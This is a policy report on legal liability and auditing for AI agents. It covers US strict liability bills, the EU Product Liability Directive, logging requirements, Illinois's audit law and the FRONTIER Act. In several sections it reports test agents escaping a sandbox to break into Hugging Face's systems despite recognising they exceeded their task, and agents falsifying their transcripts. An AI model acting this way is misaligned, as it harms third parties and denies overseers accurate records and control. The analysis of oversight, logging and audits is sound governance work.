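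### Weil's and Ohm's cases for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, who warned that nobody might be liable for an agent's crimes under current law, argued for strict liability in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He considers negligence too narrow because the claimant usually has to name a precaution the company failed to take and persuade a court that a reasonable company would have taken it. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe, so a developer can follow every established practice and still release a dangerous one. The victims then bear the losses from a risk the developer expected to profit from.

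Strict liability also affects decisions that courts rarely examine. A judge can ask whether OpenAI's sandbox was good enough, but is unlikely to ask whether OpenAI needed to run so many hacking agents at once. A developer that pays for all the harm has to consider both questions. It also has a reason to look for safeguards that no outsider would have thought of, because it benefits from fewer accidents even if no court would have required those safeguards.

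Ohm's proposal is more limited. He told the September hearing that the attack on Hugging Face exposed gaps in the laws that protect people from cyberattacks. According to LaCasse, he recommended strict liability for developers and deployers for deaths and serious physical injuries connected with AI-related cyber incidents. If a patient died because an agent disabled a hospital's computers, the family would not have to prove carelessness. Hugging Face, which suffered no physical injury, would still have to sue under the hacking law or prove negligence.

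This limit follows American law, which generally protects people's bodies more strongly than their finances. It also keeps the number of claims down. But the incidents reported so far have mostly involved access to data and computers, so Ohm's strict liability would have given developers little extra incentive to prevent them.

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, would apply strict liability based on the type of attack. Developers and some deployers would be strictly liable for harm from attacks on critical infrastructure or from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It argues that if a small hostile group that cannot pay damages uses a model to attack a water facility, the victims will receive nothing unless somebody with more money is also liable, and that the developer may have been able to prevent the misuse.

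### Innovation, open models and deployers

Strict liability can stop useful products as well as dangerous ones. Suppose the developer in the example expects to earn $3.5 million before paying for the sandbox or accidents. Under a perfectly enforced negligence rule, it buys the sandbox for $3 million, launches the agent and keeps $500,000. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $1 million for the remaining accidents. It doesn't launch the agent because it would expect to lose $500,000.

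If the developer's earnings reflect everything the agent is worth to society, giving up is the right decision, because the agent would do more harm than good. But customers often gain more from a product than they pay for it. If their extra gain is $2 million, society loses $1.5 million when the developer gives up. Supporters of strict liability can answer that under negligence, the remaining $1 million of expected damage falls on strangers, who never agreed to subsidise the product. The objection to strict liability is therefore stronger for agents with large benefits beyond what customers pay, such as those used in medical research, than for agents that mostly benefit the people who buy them.

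Open models are a harder problem because their developers often earn little from each copy and, after release, cannot withdraw a model, repair it or see who is using it. Users can also remove its safety limits. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they say strengthen defences and increase transparency. Five years of strict liability for every copy might have much the same effect as a ban on releasing the most capable open models.

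However, a developer that cannot recall its model has more reason to be careful before it publishes the weights. The British security company Mindgard bypassed the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and obtained dangerous information on cyberattacks, assassinations and biological weapons. After such demonstrations, a developer would struggle to call misuse unforeseeable. But a US judgement against Moonshot would be hard to enforce in China. A strict law could therefore burden American developers of open models while their Chinese competitors ignored it, unless it included something like the AI LEAD Act's rule on foreign developers.

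The case for holding deployers liable rests on what they control. A bank can stop its agent from making large payments without approval, at little cost, while the developer may not know that the agent has access to the payment system. The RISE Act is based on a similar assumption about doctors and lawyers, who are supposed to check what the tool tells them. A law that made only the developer pay could give the bank less reason to set a limit.

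The Future of Life Institute's bill partly avoids this because exempt deployers remain liable under other laws. But its ban on reimbursement prevents sensible bargains between companies of similar size. For example, a large bank could not promise to cover the developer's losses under the bill in exchange for wide permissions for its agent. The developer could still require payment limits in the contract, charge more for risky uses or refuse to supply the bank. The ban is easier to justify for a small business, which cannot inspect the model and has to accept the standard terms. Hawley and Murphy's approach of testing the developer's safeguards and the operator's deployment separately fits these differences better, although victims would have to prove fault against each.

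### Damage nobody can pay for

Compulsory insurance cannot cover the worst accidents. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused 10,000 losses at once. Insurers normally rely on most customers having no accident in a given year, but when thousands of businesses run agents on the same model, one fault can affect them all at once.

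The US met a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators of large reactors must carry private insurance, currently $500 million for each site. If an accident causes more damage than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a common fund. Their liability ends at a total of about $16 billion, after which Congress decides what further help to provide. This guarantees victims a large sum, but the cap also relieves the industry of paying in full for the most serious disasters.

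The Future of Life Institute's bill has no cap on liability and no insurance requirement. Its findings describe catastrophes too large for any victim or deployer to absorb or insure against, but the bill does nothing to ensure that a developer could pay for one. A company with $1 billion that might cause $100 billion of damage could pay at most 1% of the cost. Since the bill applies only to catastrophes, it gives developers a weak incentive to prevent the largest ones.

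Weil proposes making developers pay more for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a certain kind of failure causes one $1 trillion catastrophe for every 1,000 accidents costing $10 million each. Each small accident then represents about $1 billion of catastrophic risk. Weil would let courts add punitive damages that reflect this risk, even if nobody acted maliciously or recklessly, so that developers pay while they can still afford to.

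American courts would find this difficult because they would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and in this example they would be 100 times the compensation. Weil's method also needs a law that covers ordinary accidents, which Trahan's draft could provide. Under a bill that begins at 100 deaths or $1 billion, nobody could bring smaller claims that might teach a developer how to prevent a catastrophe.

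## European product liability and the records needed to prove a claim

Congress has not passed any of these bills, but the European Union has already adopted strict liability for defective software. Its Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers AI agents and other products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. (A correction in May 2026 made this date one day earlier.) The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. When the product is an agent, most of the evidence is usually on a company's computers.

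### Software and AI as products

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and expressly lists software as a product. This includes software that customers use over the internet or rent by subscription, according to the recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, in the version legislators adopted shortly before publication. In the US, claimants still have to argue that software is a product. The directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover errors in an e-book. A court might extend that exclusion to a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent that deletes a folder does more than supply information.

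The manufacturer is the company that develops a product, has somebody else make it, or sells it under its own name. A business that builds an agent on another company's model and sells it under its own brand is the agent's manufacturer, and the model's developer is the manufacturer of a component. If a defect in the model makes the agent defective, the victim can recover the full sum from either company. The companies cannot use a contract to escape liability to the victim, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. A shop that resells the agent under its original brand is normally liable only if it fails, within a month of the victim's request, to name its supplier or a responsible company in the EU. A deployer that only uses an agent it has bought is not liable under the directive.

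A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, the other products it will work with, and whether it can keep learning after it is sold. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This leaves manufacturers little room to argue that the AI acted autonomously, a defence that California's AB 316 rules out. Warnings do not make a dangerous product safe, so a vendor cannot protect itself by listing everything its agent might do wrong.

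Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. The directive removes this defence if the manufacturer still controls the software that caused the defect, or if it failed to supply a necessary safety update. A company controls its agent for as long as it can update it, so a company that runs an agent on its own servers stays in control until the service ends.

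The "development risk" defence could matter more. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. Developers will probably use this defence often, because nobody can list in advance everything a model has learned to do. But they would struggle to use it when an agent deletes the wrong files, because they already know that agents sometimes do this.

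### What damage the directive covers

Only human beings can claim compensation under the directive. It covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

The rules cover damage to property used both for work and at home, such as a laptop, but not damage to data used for both, because the legislators feared too many lawsuits.

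These limits exclude much of the harm that agents do. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so Geoffrey Fowler could not have used it to recover the money his agent spent on eggs. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned customers on October 13 that they will bear any losses themselves if they give an agent their login details. Discrimination and breaches of privacy do not qualify by themselves either, so most job applicants whom a hiring agent wrongly rejects cannot claim under the directive, though they may have claims under other laws.

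Hugging Face is a company, so it would have had no claim even if the attack had taken place in Europe after December 9. A private person who lost files in such an attack might also have no claim, because OpenAI was still testing the main model. A manufacturer is exempt if it proves that it neither put the product on the market nor into service.

### How far the member states have got

The 27 EU member states must have national laws implementing the product liability directive in force by December 9. When the law firm Reed Smith surveyed their progress in about August for *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts and seven had taken first steps. Reed Smith found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

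Germany has since passed a new product liability act to replace the one from 1989. The Bundestag, its parliament, scheduled a vote for October 8, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. A press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that the Bundestag passed the law that week. The new rules apply from December 9 and let consumers claim for lost data, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*.

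In a country that misses the deadline, a consumer cannot rely directly on the directive against a company, because directives bind governments. Judges there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows, and the consumer may be able to sue the state for the delay.

National laws will also differ a little. A comparison by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that keep the development risk defence, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft leaves it out, so a Finnish consumer could win even if nobody could have discovered the defect.

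### A small firm loses its files

Suppose a three-person architecture practice buys an agent from a software vendor, which sells it under its own brand and runs it on another company's model. An employee asks the agent to remove duplicate files from the shared drive. The agent permanently deletes six years of drawings, many of which were not duplicates, and recreating them costs €40,000.

If the practice is a company, it cannot claim under the directive, however defective the agent was. An architect who works alone without forming a company is a natural person and can claim, but cannot recover the €40,000 because the drawings are professional data. If the agent also deleted the architect's holiday photographs from the same drive, the directive would cover that loss.

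The practice can still sue under national law. Its most obvious claim is against the vendor for breach of contract, but the vendor's standard terms may limit compensation to, for example, a few months' fees. The directive bans such limits, but only for claims made under it. The practice has no contract with the model's developer, so it would usually have to prove that the developer was careless, and it would not get the help with evidence that the directive gives consumers.

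### The same loss for a consumer

Now suppose a retired teacher installs the agent at home, makes the same request and loses 20 years of family photographs. The directive covers this loss, but the compensation may be small. If a specialist can recover the files for €900, the teacher can claim the €900. If a free backup exists, there may be no financial loss to claim. If nobody can recover the photographs, compensation for their sentimental value depends on national law. Few people would hire a lawyer over €900, so claims like this are more practical if many customers bring them together.

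The teacher can sue the vendor, the model's developer or both. The developer can defend itself by proving that the fault lay in the vendor's design, for instance in letting the agent delete files permanently without confirmation. The vendor cannot defend itself by proving that the fault lay in the model, because it is liable to the teacher for the components it builds into its product.

To obtain evidence, the teacher must start a lawsuit and present enough facts to make the claim plausible. A copy of the request and a list of the missing photographs might be enough. The court must then order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which is useful if the log is thousands of lines of machine code and file names.

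Countries are implementing this power differently. Covington reports that Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order a company to compile new documents from information it already has. Finland's draft lets courts decide only how the company presents existing evidence, and does not let them enforce such orders with fines. The directive does not regulate disclosure by companies that are not defendants, so the teacher may be unable to get the developer's records if the lawsuit names only the vendor.

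The court must presume that the agent was defective in any of these situations:

- the defendant does not disclose the evidence it was supposed to disclose;
- the agent breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction causes the damage during foreseeable use.

The last of these would help if the agent had deleted a folder the teacher had told it to leave alone, but it would help less if the request had been vague, like the one that led Anthropic's agent to delete shared branches. The teacher could then ask for a more general presumption, which applies if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The teacher would only have to show that a defect is likely, without explaining how the AI system works. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which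 may conflict with the directive.

If the defect is established and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The vendor's best argument may be that the teacher approved the deletion, because a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was partly at fault. But the recitals give a machine operator's lapse of concentration as an example of foreseeable behaviour, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. A vendor that relies on approval prompts should therefore expect many customers to approve actions without reading the prompts, and a court could find an agent defective if its safety depends on customers paying attention.

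### The records that decide a claim

Both sides of this dispute need an account of what happened on the teacher's computer. Six kinds of record would supply most of it:

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The instruction | Whether the teacher asked only for duplicates to go |
| The permissions | Who gave the agent access to the photographs and the power to delete them permanently |
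| Each tool call | Which command the software ran, when, and what the computer returned |
| The model version | Which model chose the command, and whose it was |
| The approvals | Who approved the deletion, and what the prompt displayed |
| The responsible party | Which company ran the agent, and for which user |

The approval record should include the wording of the prompt and the number of earlier requests that day, so that it proves more than the fact that someone clicked.

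The version number may also determine which law applies. An agent that went on sale before December 9 falls under the old rules, but an update that substantially changes it counts as a new product. An expert who wants to test whether the agent tends to delete the wrong files also needs the model, so the version number is much less useful if the developer has retired that model and kept no copy.

### What the AI Act requires companies to log

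The EU's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems, and that requirement has been postponed along with the Act's rules on human oversight. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that companies can recognise risks and monitor how the systems work. The article mostly doesn't specify what the log must contain, and it lists minimum entries only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it.

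Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. The recitals of the Product Liability Directive connect it to the AI Act, because under them a court should presume that a product is defective if it lacks logging that the law requires.

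The AI Act's logging requirements and the directive's compensation rules often cover different agents. The AI Act requires logs from agents that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, but the harm these agents cause is mostly financial loss and discrimination, which the directive does not compensate. The directive compensates for deleted photographs, but an agent that tidies a home computer is not high-risk, so the AI Act does not require it to keep a log. The two laws overlap more for medical devices and other systems that can physically injure people.

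Six months is also short compared with the three years a victim has to sue, counted from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the responsible company. If an agent deletes photographs in January and their owner looks for them in September, a log kept for six months will already be gone. The directive requires a defendant to disclose evidence "at the defendant's disposal", but does not specify what happens if the defendant has already deleted it on a lawful schedule. A victim should therefore ask every company involved to preserve its logs as soon as the loss comes to light.

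Storing logs for longer costs more. If an agent makes 200 tool calls a day and each entry takes up five kilobytes, its log grows by one megabyte a day. For 10,000 users, that is about 3.7 terabytes a year, which a software company can easily store. If the agent works through a browser and the log includes a 500-kilobyte screenshot for every call, the total is about 100 times larger.

Privacy is a more serious problem because a complete log of an agent that handles email contains the messages, including those from people who never agreed to the agent's use. Data protection law restricts how long a company may keep them, and the log would be valuable to a thief. Companies can reduce the risk by recording the command and the file name but not the file's contents, though an investigator may then be unable to tell whether hidden instructions in a message misled the agent.

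### Identifiers and tamper-evident logs

The teacher at least knows which agent did the damage, but a stranger whose computer an agent attacks may not. A website could record the identifiers that Shavit and colleagues and *Visibility into AI Agents* proposed, then use them to trace whoever was behind an agent after an incident.

Identifiers work best with agents whose operators want to be recognised. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials, so they probably would not have presented an identifier. Refusing to deal with unidentified agents does not stop an agent that breaks in.

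A victim who does find the right company has to trust its log. Tamper-evident logging makes later changes detectable by means of a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. Practically any change to the data produces a different code. Each entry's code also depends on the one before it:

*hₙ* = *H*(*rₙ*, *hₙ₋₁*)

Here *rₙ* is the *n*th entry, *hₙ* is its code and *H* is the hash function. If somebody alters entry 40 in a log of 1,000, every code from the 40th onwards stops matching. The company could recalculate them all to hide the change, so it has to send the latest code regularly to someone outside its control, such as a timestamping service. The recipient sees only the code, so it learns nothing practical about the customer's files. If the company sends a code every hour, it can secretly rewrite at most the last hour of entries.

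A tamper-evident log protects a record only after somebody has written it. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts, and such a log would have preserved the false entries. The software that executes the agent's commands therefore has to write the log, in a place the agent cannot reach. Even then, a company could leave out entries from the start, though an outside auditor might notice this by comparing the log with the records of the services the agent used.

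### Written reasoning as evidence

Records of tool calls show what an agent did but seldom why. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research advised Congress to preserve agents' written reasoning, which can partly explain their actions. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators learned from this reasoning that some agents had recognised they were going beyond their task. If the teacher's agent had written that a folder probably held originals and then deleted it anyway, the vendor would find it hard to deny a defect. This evidence also depends on how developers train their models, because a future model might reason in a form that people cannot read.

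An agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its action. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both are old models, and the test used exam questions rather than long tasks, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. But if an agent wrote that it thought the user had agreed, that doesn't prove this belief led it to act. Anthropic withholds such explanations from its auto mode classifier, and a judge has the same reason to be cautious about them. The reasoning is most useful as a lead that investigators can check against the tool calls.

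Developers have a financial reason to store less of an AI agent's reasoning, because those records can reveal a defect that a claimant would otherwise struggle to prove. No general rule in the directive requires companies to create or store them.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, came closer to addressing the architects' problem, a loss that product liability does not cover. It was meant to make it easier to sue over AI under each country's fault-based rules. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, and the breach had probably influenced what the AI system did, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the system's behaviour. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Businesses as well as consumers could have used these rules.

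Even under this proposal, the architects would still have had to prove that the vendor or developer was careless. Their agent is not high-risk, so the disclosure rule would not have applied, and they would have received the presumption only if the court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

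### The Munich ruling on Google's summaries

National law can already help a business when the evidence is publicly visible. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich issued an interim injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that a summary had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams and operating under changing names. The claimants were two companies in a Munich media group, according to PPC Land.

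A Munich court rejected Google's argument that users were responsible for checking its AI Overviews and treated the summaries as Google's own words, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), published in June. Air Canada had lost on similar grounds over its chatbot. Security Management reports that the Munich court also held that free speech protection does not cover the summaries, and that Google will appeal.

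The Product Liability Directive could not have produced this result, because it does not cover claims by companies or damage to reputation. The false statements also appeared on a public page, so the claimants could prove what the system had produced without seeing Google's internal records, an advantage that an agent's victim often lacks.

In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as a company answers for the writers it hires. Otherwise a business could escape liability by replacing people with software. He estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the real number is probably lower. Schneier's rule is simple for victims because the deployer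 is usually the company they can see. But unless a small business could recover the money from the developer, it would have to pay for faults in a model it cannot inspect.

### The debate of October 2026

The attack on Hugging Face revived interest in a separate European liability law. In a European Parliament debate on October 22, Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive "a big mistake", Stanciuc reports. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new act that also covers the testing and development of AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman has raised a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

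Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, took the same view at a summit in Dublin that month. The Act became stronger in August, when the Commission gained the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. It has already questioned several companies. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a member of the Parliament, had said publicly that enforcement is still too weak.

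Kokalari and Virkkunen's argument is stronger for prevention than for compensation. A fine may make a developer more careful, but it does not restore a victim's files or pay for recreating them. If an agent attacked a company's systems during a test in Europe, the company would still have to find a claim in national law. Van Sparrentak's proposal addresses that case most directly.

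## Illinois's compulsory yearly audit and the federal FRONTIER Act

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which makes Illinois the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. California and New York already had transparency and reporting rules for these companies, but Illinois added a yearly audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An outside auditor can read a company's records while the company still has time to correct the problems they reveal, whereas a victim usually sees them only after the harm. The bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

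### Who needs an audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires an audit only of a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A business that only uses another company's model in an agent does not need an audit, regardless of how much damage the agent could do.

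Computing power is a convenient threshold but an indirect measure of danger. If developers learn to build an equally capable model with too few operations to meet the threshold, the law does not cover it.

The law is also limited to catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. The attack on Hugging Face was the kind of incident the law describes, but it caused far too little harm to meet the threshold. An auditor would still have reason to examine it, because the weaknesses that allowed it could also allow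 something worse.

### What the auditor checks and sees

From January 1, 2028, a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its written plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must explain the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft, responds to serious incidents, and handles risks from models it uses internally. The company sets its own danger thresholds and chooses its own precautions.

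The audit requirement begins on the same day or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with this part of the law, which includes following its own plan, and describes and explains any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the plan have the power to carry it out. That check could have been useful at OpenAI, where the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board.

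The company must give the auditor all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The law does not mention interviews with staff or access to the models. An auditor could argue that access to materials implies some of this, but a reluctant company could just as easily argue that it doesn't.

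Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow. State officials also receive the redacted version, so they would find it hard to tell whether a missing page contained a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

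Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. A company that skips the audit or breaks its own plan can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers, one with $500 million in revenue. People harmed by a violation cannot sue under this law, but they keep any other legal claims they have.

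### Compliance, adequacy and testing

"Audit" can refer to checks of quite different things. OpenAI's new rule on severe security alerts can illustrate the difference. Under the rule, responders should pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

A compliance check determines whether OpenAI follows the rule. The auditor would look up the year's severe alerts and see how long each test kept running. This is ordinary audit work, and two competent auditors with the same records should agree.

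In an adequacy check, the auditor judges whether the rule is good enough. The agents needed hours to take over Hugging Face's systems, so 30 minutes might be fast enough. But the rule applies only to alerts classified as severe, so the auditor would have to judge whether OpenAI classifies them sensibly, and experts could reasonably disagree about that.

Testing the model shows how it behaves, for example how often it tries to leave a sandbox when its task is impossible. The tester needs the model and enough computing power to run it many times, and preferably a version without the safety filters that might conceal a problem. A good result would not show that OpenAI's staff respond properly to alarms.

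Illinois requires a check only of whether a company follows its own plan. A company with a weak plan could therefore pass, while one with an ambitious plan could fail by missing one of its own deadlines. Because breaking the plan can lead to a fine, lawyers have a reason to replace "within 30 minutes" with "promptly". The law limits this a little by requiring the company to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its plan. Journalists and competitors would at least notice the new wording, but a company whose plan was vague from the start would have no such change to justify.

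### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would add the adequacy check. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who later drafted the CLAIM Act, introduced it in July 2026. The bill uses the same computing threshold as Illinois but places the heaviest duties on the companies that earn and spend the most.

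The FRONTIER Act would require a "large" developer to have a yearly compliance audit, in terms that closely follow the Illinois law. A "very large" developer would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), an outside body federally licensed to assess developers. The IVO would continually assess whether the company's plan and practices are adequate, both for models it sells and for those it uses only internally.

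| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act assessment by an IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Revenue above $500 million in a year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Standard | The law's requirements and the company's own plan | The company's own plan | Whether precautions make the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk |
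| Reports | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, staff and systems | Necessary materials, staff and systems |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

Because fines under the federal bill accrue daily, a company that went 100 days without the required audit could owe up to $100 million, whereas a first violation in Illinois costs at most $1 million.

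The IVO's standard is hard to apply because nobody can currently estimate the probability of a catastrophe to within a factor of ten. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but could cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. If the chance is one in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. The standard also allows a more profitable or useful model to be more dangerous, and the people harmed by a catastrophe may not be the ones who benefit from the model.

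A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs, set minimum requirements for companies' plans and receive incident reports. The Under Secretary could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them, so the bill offers no simple way to respond if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far, likes that it leaves technical standards out of the statute. Each IVO would propose its own methods and keep them up to date. This suits a changing technology, but the bill therefore does not guarantee any particular test of the model.

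After an IVO's report, the company would have 14 days to explain how it will correct any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether the plan is adequate. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report it within seven days. An imminent catastrophic risk would have to be reported to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, making the audit's finding a checkpoint. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. An order under the House "kill switch" bill has no such time limit.

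Victims of a catastrophe could not sue an IVO for approving the model unless the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations would accept work in which one mistake could bankrupt them. But immunity also gives IVOs less financial reason to be careful. The main remaining penalty would be losing their licence, which the bill requires if an IVO overlooked a serious failure.

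### Support for the bill and its prospects

OpenAI supports only "parts of" the bill, including the audits, according to its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, who is quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). This was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment. In June, it had proposed a federal framework based on state laws, including SB 315, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

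The bill would also displace similar state laws by barring states from imposing their own duties on developers concerning audits, transparency or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 315 among the laws it would displace. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, the first Illinois audit might never take place. According to Trahan's office, the consumer group Public Knowledge came to support the bill after its sponsors limited this override to catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied, responding with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

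*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing AI models, in response to the attack on Hugging Face. In early September, the bill was still pending in the House, assigned to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes first.

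Even if the bill passed quickly, assessments would take time to follow. If it became law on January 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due around the end of June. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first suitable licence, so the first report might not arrive until the end of 2028.

### How access limits an auditor's conclusions

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and co-authors published *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit can justify. Level 1 is a short audit of particular systems, done with limited access, much like the outside testing companies already arrange. At higher levels, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's own account. Level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive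 the auditor, and is meant to be strong enough to support a treaty between countries.

An auditor might read 40 incident reports and find that staff followed the plan each time. If the company selected those reports, the auditor can conclude only that staff complied in those 40 cases. If the auditor can search the incident system, the conclusion can cover every recorded incident. To detect unrecorded incidents, the auditor also needs to compare the incident system with network logs and question employees privately. The auditor may write "no material deviations" in any of these situations, so readers need to know what access the auditor had.

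METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack had the same limitation, since its investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly. Agents had also falsified transcripts, which means that even an honest company can unknowingly give an auditor misleading evidence. The auditor therefore needs some records that the agents could not access.

By this measure, the Illinois audit probably belongs near the bottom of the scale. It covers the whole company, not just one system, but it guarantees the auditor access only to documents. The FRONTIER Act would allow a higher level, because an IVO could ask for access to staff and systems, and its report would have to describe any material limits on that access. The Illinois auditor must describe the information it reviewed but need not describe what the company withheld.

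### What happens between audits

An accurate yearly audit can still come too late to prevent harm. At least 46 days passed between the first time OpenAI's agents reached the internet and their break-in at Hugging Face. A yearly audit held on a date unrelated to the problem has a 46/365 chance, or about 13%, of falling within a given 46-day period. With an audit every six months, the chance is about 25%. A later audit could still find the warnings in the records, but only after the attack.

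Frequent updates can also make some audit findings outdated before publication. Suppose a developer replaces its main agent model every two months, an audit takes three months, and the company then has 30 days to publish the report. By then, customers may be using a model two versions newer than the one in use when the audit began. The findings about management may still be valid, since a company does not usually reorganise its security team with each release, but findings about how the model behaves go out of date much sooner.

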